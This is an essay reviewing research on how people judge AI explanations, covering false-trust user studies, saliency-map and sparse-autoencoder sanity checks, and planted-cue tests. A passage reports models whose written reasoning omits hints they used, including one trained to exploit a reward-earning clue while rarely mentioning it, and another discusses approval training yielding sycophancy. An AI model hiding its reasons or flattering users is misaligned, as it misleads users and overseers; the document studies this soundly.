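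In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They chose this task so that participants could follow an explanation but could rarely check the answer themselves.

Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. They judged whether each answer was correct and earned an extra $0.25 for every correct judgement. There were five groups, which the paper gives as 25 people each, though the published percentages imply 24 in two of them. All the groups saw the problem and the answer, and four groups also saw one of the following:

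- **A reasoning trace**, the text that DeepSeek R1 had generated before giving its answer.
- **A summary** of that trace, written by GPT-4o-mini. Several large AI companies show users something similar.
- **A one-sided explanation**, written afterwards by another model, DeepSeek V3. The researchers told it to explain why the answer was correct, even if the answer was wrong.
- **Arguments for and against** the answer, also written afterwards by DeepSeek V3, with up to 250 words for each side.

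The researchers define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

People who saw one-sided explanations accepted 74 of 100 right answers and 58 of 100 wrong ones. Their false trust was therefore 43.9%, because 58 of the 132 answers they accepted were wrong. The fourth column below shows discrimination, calculated from the published acceptance rates.

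| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

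False trust depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. Half the answers in this study were wrong, so someone who accepted answers at random would have had false trust of about 50%. If 10% of the answers had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study, false trust in the reasoning-trace group would have been about 7%. The figures are useful for comparing the groups, but they don't predict how often users will be misled in everyday life.

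### How the data compare with the paper's claims

In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" because they make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. They write that only presenting arguments both for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The table doesn't support this. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer (75.0% against 60.4%), but almost the same share of wrong answers (54.0% against 54.2%). Their discrimination was 21.0 points, about the same as the 20.8 points for people who saw arguments on both sides. People who saw the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, although the paper says that only the two-sided explanation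 had both effects.

The introduction contains a stronger claim, that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. But the answer-only group had the highest false trust. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge can't judge an answer without an explanation. That may well be right, but it would mean the explanations helped people somewhat, which is the opposite of what the abstract implies.

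Their significance tests compare each group only with the people who saw arguments for and against. They therefore include no test of whether a trace, a summary or a one-sided explanation was better or worse than the answer alone. Two of the tests of people's judgements were significant:

- People who saw arguments on both sides judged answers more accurately than the answer-only group (60.4% against 53.1%, p = 0.032).
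- People who saw one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers than people who saw arguments on both sides (58.0% against 46.9%, p = 0.017).

The study found no sign that accuracy differed between the trace and the arguments on both sides (p = 0.933). The two significant results are also fragile. They come from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between problems. In a plain comparison of percentages, the 7.3-point gain over the answer-only group has a plausible range from a 2.6-point loss to a 17.0-point gain. The researchers made 12 comparisons of this kind, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many.

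The remaining, narrower claim is that a one-sided explanation may lead people to accept more wrong answers than an explanation that also argues against the answer. Compared with the answer alone, one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points and acceptance of right answers by about 14, so the results don't show that they are worse than no explanation.

The claim that two-sided explanations are best for people with no idea how to solve a problem is also doubtful. In those cases, people who saw the trace judged 58.9% of answers correctly and had false trust of 43.9%. People who saw arguments for both sides did slightly worse on each measure, with 56.7% and 45.9%. These differences are too small to show which type of explanation is better.

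Even so, the study is evidence against using human confidence as a metric. If a developer ranked the explanations by how many answers people accepted, right or wrong, the one-sided explanation would come first, with 66.0%. The two-sided explanation, which gives arguments for and against, would come last, with 57.3%, the same as no explanation. If we count every rejected answer as an error, its δ is 1, so it appears to have no effect. But if we count wrong judgements instead, the error falls from 46.9% to 39.6% and δ is 0.84. The two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the two changes cancelled out in the total.

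Participants also rated their trust in the AI on a seven-point scale, but the published tables don't include these ratings. They would have been useful for checking whether trust was related to how many answers people accepted or to how well people judged those answers.

### An explanation by a model that did not give the answer

After each problem, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. This question concerns the first sense of "correct", and the replies are the study's most striking result.

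| Explanation | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% |

People gave the best ratings to an explanation that DeepSeek V3 wrote from only the problem and DeepSeek R1's answer. When the answer was wrong, DeepSeek V3 had to invent an argument for it. Its explanation could match how DeepSeek R1 had reached the answer only by coincidence, or because there are few ways to solve a problem. The differences in ratings are much better established than the differences in accuracy. People rated the one-sided explanation higher than the two-sided one and the trace lower, and both differences were significant at p < 0.001.

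The reasoning trace was at least part of what the model generated on the way to its answer, but finding out whether such traces are faithful needs a different kind of test. Its low rating therefore doesn't show that people wrongly rejected the true explanation. A simpler reason may be that people were rating how easy the text was to follow. In the published example, an integral from calculus, the model repeatedly stops in the trace to check the same rule and ends with notes on how to format the answer. The one-sided explanation covers the same material in a few tidy steps.

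That explanation is reasonable, but it is a problem for the confidence metric. People who are asked how the AI reached its answer seem to be judging whether the explanation is true, but they can only go by how well the text makes sense to them. Jacovi and Goldberg predicted this, arguing that people asked about faithfulness will judge plausibility.

Helpfulness ratings also didn't reliably indicate whether people had judged the answer correctly. When people rated the trace as helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. There were about 200 judgements in total, so this gap in accuracy could be due to chance. The pattern was reversed for arguments on both sides, where people judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful and 50.9% when they didn't. A researcher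 would need to know which pattern applies before using such ratings to choose an explanation.

### How arguments on both sides might help

In the two-sided explanation of the same integral, the model had to argue both for and against the answer, which was correct. To argue against it, the model listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as mishandling a substitution or getting a sign wrong, but didn't find one in the solution. A participant who noticed this had a reason to accept the answer.

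If the arguments against wrong answers are usually more specific, readers can learn something from comparing the two sides, but the researchers did not measure the quality of the arguments. A list of possible mistakes might instead just make people more suspicious. Suspicion alone would lower acceptance of right answers too, but people accepted them more often than the answer-only group did, so they probably got some information from the arguments. With about 25 people in each group, it is hard to be more definite.

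Bansal and colleagues had less success when they argued for both the model's first and second choices. But their participants could already judge the reviews fairly well by themselves, while the high-school graduates were close to guessing when they saw only an answer.

### Preferred formats and overlooked errors

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) studied the layout of a model's reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then inserted a single error into some of the solutions, such as a miscalculation or a false premise. Fifty people looked for the errors, rated how much they would rely on the reasoning, and later said which format they preferred.

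The table gives four of the formats. In the plain one, the model works through the problem step by step. In the others, it states a plan first, splits the problem into smaller ones, or adapts a general template.

| Format | Preferred overall | Willingness to rely on it, out of 5 | Located the inserted error | Saw an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 4.04 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
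| Plan, then solution | 26% | 3.88 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Smaller problems | 22% | 3.52 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template | 14% | 3.54 | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Lim and colleagues emphasise the gap between what people preferred and what helped them. People who saw the most popular format, which starts with a plan, located only 57.1% of the errors. But that format led in popularity by only two people out of 50. The difference in false alarms is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the rates are consistent with 2 mistakes in 26 solutions for plain steps and 5 in 26 for the format with a plan.

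The difference in finding errors is better supported. The rates are consistent with people finding 21 of 22 errors in plain steps and 12 of 21 in the format with a plan, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Both rates may be higher than in normal use, since each person saw the same problem in all six formats and could compare a faulty solution with a correct one.

Ratings of reliance were a somewhat better guide than preferences. People said they would rely most on plain steps, which was also the best format for finding errors, so a researcher could have used these ratings to choose the best format. The ratings were misleading below first place, however. People were more willing to rely on the format with a plan than on the one with smaller problems, even though they found far fewer errors with the plan.

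### Persuasive wording, and an experiment in which explanations helped

If fluent explanations mislead people, more persuasive ones might mislead them more. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with an explanation. The researchers had asked for explanations that were neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

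People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation. More persuasive explanations didn't increase this further, and the effect seemed to weaken with the most extreme wording, perhaps because people recognised the attempt to persuade them. The researchers had expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it was similar in all the groups, as was the match between people's confidence in their decisions and how often they were right.

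This suggests that developers may not be able to keep raising human confidence by making explanations pushier. The neutral explanation was enough to increase reliance, and users are least likely to be wary of that kind.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* contains the best result for explanations written by language models, although explanations brought no gain elsewhere in the paper. Participants answered questions from the logic sections of the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam that Bansal and colleagues also used. They saw the AI's prediction either alone or with probabilities, an explanation by experts, or an explanation by a language model.

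| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Prediction with probabilities | 47.0% |
| Prediction only | 48.5% |
| Explanation by experts | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

Only the people given the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, which got 60% right. They agreed with 89.2% of its correct predictions. When it was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time, so they accepted at most 52.5% of its wrong predictions. Their discrimination, the difference between these two acceptance rates, was therefore at least 36.7 points, well above any in the study of exam problems by Palod and colleagues.

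The same group also gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, with 4.45 for trust. In this study, a researcher who chose the explanation people trusted most would also have picked the one that helped most. The percentages are consistent with groups of only about 20 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the 24-point gap between the language model's explanations and the prediction alone is large.

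A likely reason is that everything needed to answer a logic question is on the page. Someone who reads a fluent argument for the wrong answer can check it against the text and see where it fails. The high-school graduates could not do this with an integral they had never learned to solve, nor could most of the people who judged answers to specialist exam questions in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. This explanation is only a guess, because it relies on a comparison across different studies. But it fits the broader pattern that confidence is a better guide when people can check what they are told.

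### Approval as a source of convincing explanations

Kim and colleagues suggest that training models on human approval is part of the reason these explanations are so convincing when the answer is wrong. Language models rarely give an answer without supporting details, probably because people prefer longer responses and RLHF makes models produce more of what people prefer. Psychologists have also found that people favour explanations that are longer, more detailed or seem more informative.

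Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of explanations on subjects they don't know, and pick the longer one in 60 pairs. A language model trained on their choices will learn to write longer explanations. Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment suggests that users will then become more confident in the model's answers, but no better at telling which are right.

Palod and colleagues similarly speculate that their one-sided explanations were so persuasive because developers had optimised the model to satisfy users. They cite research in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users even when users were wrong.

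Approval training can also do good, because raters who know a subject will mark down wrong answers and bad arguments, and the model can learn from that. The danger is greatest where raters can't check what they are reading, because then they must judge it mostly by how convincing it sounds.

RLHF can create a problem close to the one Herman feared would arise as researchers kept the explanation methods people liked. It does so faster, because a single model can go through thousands of choices based on what people like before anyone uses it. A high confidence rating for the model's explanations is therefore weak evidence that they are good, since the model may have learned to produce whatever earns high ratings.

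None of these studies tested that account directly. They used finished models, whose explanations could also be persuasive because the models learned from many textbooks and worked solutions written by people who had the right answer. A direct test would have the same model explain the same right and wrong answers before and after approval training. If people accepted more answers after the training but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed the same, the training would have made the explanations more convincing without making them more informative.

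## Tests that compare an explanation with the model itself

Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed human confidence for cases where researchers have no explicit metric. Since 2017, researchers have invented many metrics, including tests that need no users. Some of these tests change the model and check whether the explanation changes too. Others use a model whose reasons the researchers already know and check whether the explanation matches them. Both kinds test whether an explanation is true of the model, which is the first sense of "correct".

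Researchers still have not agreed on a score for explanation methods. *Interpretation Quality Score for Measuring the Quality of Interpretability Methods* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2022) applied six explanation methods to a model that had labelled a film review negative. One method gave the word "arc" a strong positive weight, another a strong negative weight, and a third no weight.

The proposed score has three parts: how far the method's words overlap with the words people pick, how short the explanation is, and how well people can reproduce the model's output with its help. Suppose we use it to compare two explanations of the complaints classifier that relies on order numbers. Both are equally short, and the employee gives the classifier's label after reading either one. If the three parts have equal weight, the false explanation ("late" and "broken") could score 1, while the true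 one would score only 0.67 because nobody would pick an order number as the sign of a complaint. So even a score with a formula can reward an explanation for agreeing with people.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test that doesn't depend on what people expect. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. If a heat map describes what the network has learned, destroying the weights should change the map. The test works like this:

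1. Make a heat map of a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Do the same to the next layer, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, by eye and with measures of similarity.

For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 stages. By the end, the network could no longer recognise anything.

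Plain gradient maps, which show how strongly the output responds to each pixel, changed as the weights did, and so did Grad-CAM's maps. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps throughout. Integrated gradients adds up the responses as the picture gradually appears from a blank one. Its labelling of pixels as counting for or against the output became random almost at once, but the outline of the bird was still visible after several stages, so someone looking at the map might not notice anything wrong.

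In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance at labelling new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

The maps looked right because they mostly showed edges. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, produces pictures strikingly like some of these heat maps. People also expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's outline, so Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias. They show that edges can appear even with a very simple network with one random filter. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are switched on, and that pattern is the same across a plain area but changes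 at an edge.

This gives a new reason to doubt one of the trust experiments described earlier. Crowd workers in the Grad-CAM study rated VGG-16 as more reliable than AlexNet based on maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed here. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a map can depend on a network's architecture (how its layers are arranged) without depending on its weights. VGG-16 and AlexNet have different architectures, so the workers might have given much the same ratings to untrained versions of both, though nobody has reported testing this.

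However, the verdict on Guided Grad-CAM may be too harsh. Part of its map comes from Grad-CAM, which passed, and workers could often tell which of two objects a map was about. That would be hard to explain if the map contained no information about the trained network. The fine detail from guided backpropagation probably has the most influence on the comparison.

Later papers found that the result depends on how researchers run the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures and passed the test. In a photograph of a single bird, almost any map will highlight the bird, so the test is less informative. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the result also depends on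 how researchers randomise the weights. The choice of similarity measure matters too. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies the test to a new image classifier, the maps before and after randomisation were more alike on one measure of correlation than on another.

Low similarity doesn't show that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, although that paper takes it as a sign that they are. A program that fed the network's weights into a random-number generator and coloured the pixels accordingly would also pass the test, because its maps would change completely whenever the weights did, but the maps would be meaningless. The test can therefore only rule out bad methods.

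### Labelled features in untrained language models

Researchers have since tried the same idea on *sparse autoencoders*, tools that split a language model's internal activity into features that people can label. At each word, a layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, x. The autoencoder approximates it as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each z is how active that feature is. Nearly all the z's are zero at any one time. A separate language model looks at the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label, such as "words about deadlines". To score the label, researchers give it to a language model and ask which new passages will activate the feature.

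This automated score is still in use. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for the neurons of a new kind of language model and 0.605 for those of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Guessing would score 0.5. The paper justifies the score partly by its close agreement with human assessments of how interpretable neurons are.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, computed similar scores for Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models have between 70 million and about 7 billion weights. The scores were often close to those for the trained models, especially for the larger ones. The scores still carried some information, since they fell almost to chance when the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of words.

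A likely reason is that text itself has structure. Even a random network responds consistently to the word "deadline", so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and a labeller can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few distinct words or word fragments. In trained models, features became less tied to single words in later layers. The labels for random networks could therefore describe the features accurately without revealing anything the model had learned.

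In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared four common measures on fully trained autoencoders and on ones whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points. They did not alter the language model.

| Measure | Fully trained | Held near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| How well the features reproduce the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
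| How well labels predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features detect concepts such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How cleanly features can change one fact and leave others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

None of the four measures separates the two versions by much. But the "close to random" rule let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the measure in the top row fell to 0.58 and the one in the bottom row to between 0.57 and 0.62. So the measures can detect a fully random autoencoder, but they are poor at detecting one that has learned only part of what it should.

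The researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 features they had chosen, some much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers could see this difference by checking against the list of true features, but not by measuring how well each design reproduced the data.

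### False positives and rival explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanation methods have the same problem. Someone who checks 200 patterns of activity in a random network at the usual 5% threshold should expect about ten to look meaningful. The paper reports such patterns from a search for signs of positive and negative film reviews in a language model with random weights.

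One recommended test is to compare every finding with what the same method produces on a randomised network. For probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

Such a correction won't help when several incompatible explanations fit the same model equally well. In the complaints example, either "late" or "broken" was enough to keep the probability high. One researcher could show that "late" was sufficient and another that "broken" was, but no experiment on that message could show that either was the only cause. Large networks contain many such backups, so when a researcher disables one part, another may take over. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore suggests that researchers state exactly which questions an explanation should answer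 and test it on those.

### Training a model to use a known cue

To know in advance what a correct explanation should include, researchers can train a model on data in which an irrelevant cue predicts the label. They then confirm that the model uses the cue and check whether the explanation includes it. An early example was the husky classifier, where the cue was snow.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could classify the empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use them. The 15 explanation methods they tested generally placed weight on the background, as they should have.

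In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a visual cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in X-rays and photographs of dogs. They first checked each model by adding the cue to new pictures. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue switched more than 85% of its outputs to the class linked to that cue, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

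The researchers then compared each heat map with a map that highlighted only the cue. The table gives the average similarity for dog photographs containing the tag. They treat similarity above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

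These maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the model ignored it as when the model used it, and slightly more with plain gradients. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the model was using it. The gaps were wider for X-rays of hands, where guided backpropagation scored 0.81 for the flawed model and 0.61 for the normal one. None of the methods could reliably reveal that a model relied on the blur.

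Guided backpropagation highlighted a known tag better than any other method, even though it had failed the randomisation test. The two results are compatible because a printed tag consists almost entirely of sharp edges. A researcher who tested only the flawed model would have ranked this method first, so a planted-cue test also needs a model without the flaw.

### Flaws that users were not told about

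Unlike the researchers, who knew which cue they had planted, a user with a real model doesn't know what to look for. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only some participants about possible irrelevant cues.

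Besides SmoothGrad, they tested two methods that don't produce heat maps. TCAV measures how strongly the model responds to a concept that the user names, such as stripes. Influence functions find the training pictures that most affected an output. The table gives the median recommendations.

| What participants saw | Not told: normal model | Not told: flawed model | Told: normal model | Told: flawed model |
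|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who hadn't been warned, though the median ratings differed slightly. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the flawed model one point lower than the normal model, while people who saw only outputs rated both 4. The lower rating was still at the midpoint of the scale, and someone who is undecided about a model may not prevent its use. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV leaned towards rejecting the flawed model, and TCAV works only if someone thinks of the right concept to test.

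In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The median recommendation for a model that relied on the background was 2 or 3, depending on the explanation method, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal model. Most participants noticed that the heat maps highlighted something unexpected, yet some still recommended the flawed model. Participants rejected other kinds of faulty model more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the breed names were wrong, and the heat maps had little influence.

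These results help explain why the husky experiment succeeded, since a small tag or a slight blur is much harder for people to notice than a large patch of snow. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues after all. But a measure can detect a difference between two sets of explanations that a person would miss.

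### Hints in written reasoning

A planted cue can also test the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. In the best-known test of this kind, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and another hid the answer in data attached to the question. If a model changed its answer to the hinted option, it had probably used the hint, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned it.

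Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 40 questions and mentions the hint in its reasoning on 10 of them. Its rate is 25%, before any correction for answers that would have changed by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rate was also 25%, and DeepSeek R1's was 39%. Their unfaithful reasoning, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than their faithful reasoning. This is worrying because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident.

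Chen and colleagues also trained a model on tasks where a planted clue pointed to a wrong answer that earned full marks. The model learned to follow the clue more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned the clue in fewer than 2% of cases. User ratings would not have revealed this, because the written reasoning made a plausible case for the answer without mentioning the clue.

These rates come from models released in early 2025 and may not hold for newer ones. They also concern hints that a model can use without writing anything down. When a model needs its written steps to reach the answer, as it may on a long calculation, the steps are more likely to reflect what it did. Mentioning the hint also doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is faithful.

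Some newer models do part of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Researchers have proposed explanations of how these hidden steps lead to an answer, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites findings from 2026 that the steps often don't cause the answer at all.

### Why formal measures disagree

Many formal tests, like the masking test in the Grad-CAM study, remove parts of the input and record how much the model's output changes. But a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike the pictures the network was trained on, so the output may change because of the square itself rather than what it covers. Researchers can avoid this by retraining the network on masked pictures, but then they are testing a different network from the one they wanted to explain. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and others, which found that such tests rank explanation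 methods inconsistently.

Their own experiment with birds and dogs shows how much a method's score can depend on the answer key. A simple key gave all the weight to the background and none to the animal. An adjusted key changed these weights using a heat map of the background without an animal. Of the 15 methods, VarGrad scored the highest with the adjusted key (0.98) and nearly the lowest with the simple one (0.075). A method scores better with the adjusted key if it marks the same parts of the background whether or not an animal is there, and with the simple key if it marks the whole background.

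A measure can also give a better score to a less accurate explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, applied LIME to a decision tree that identified the copyists of a twelfth-century Bible. They could read the tree's rules, so they knew which features mattered. With the original data, LIME ranked those features at the top, and its formula had a fit of 0.13, where 1 is perfect. When they replaced three features with a meaningless value, LIME gave partly wrong reasons, but the fit rose to 0.39.

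It makes sense to test the measures themselves. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes new faithfulness tests and tries them on a model with a planted cue, to see whether they score the explanation methods that reveal the cue higher. The paper reports that the tests can help users pick better methods.

As with the husky classifier, though, natural cues may not resemble the planted one. Researchers usually plant a single strong cue and make sure the model depends on it. A real complaints classifier might rely slightly on order numbers, message length and the word "late", with each mattering only in some messages. An explanation method that can find a hospital tag might miss all of these cues, just as methods that found the tag missed the blur.

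### What is left for human judgement

Researchers now rarely lack a formal test. Anyone with access to a model's weights can scramble them and see whether an explanation changes, and anyone who can train a model can plant a cue and see whether the explanation identifies it. But these tests mostly assess a *method*, on models chosen for the purpose. They can't establish that a particular explanation of an ordinary model's output is true, which is often what the user wants to know.

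People still have to decide what counts as a flaw. A formal test may show that a model uses a hospital tag to estimate the age of a child's bones, but someone who knows medicine has to judge that the tag is irrelevant. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that defining an irrelevant cue ultimately requires expertise in the subject. Experts can also suggest which cues to test for, which matters a great deal with a method such as TCAV that can only find cues someone has named.

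People also have to judge whether they can understand and use an explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez want researchers to narrow down the candidates with formal measures, then show only a few explanations to participants. They do not mean their metrics to replace user studies. This is close to Herman's advice to establish faithfulness before adapting an explanation to its users. Researchers could then discard a heat map that barely changes when the network is scrambled, before participants see it and perhaps find it convincing.
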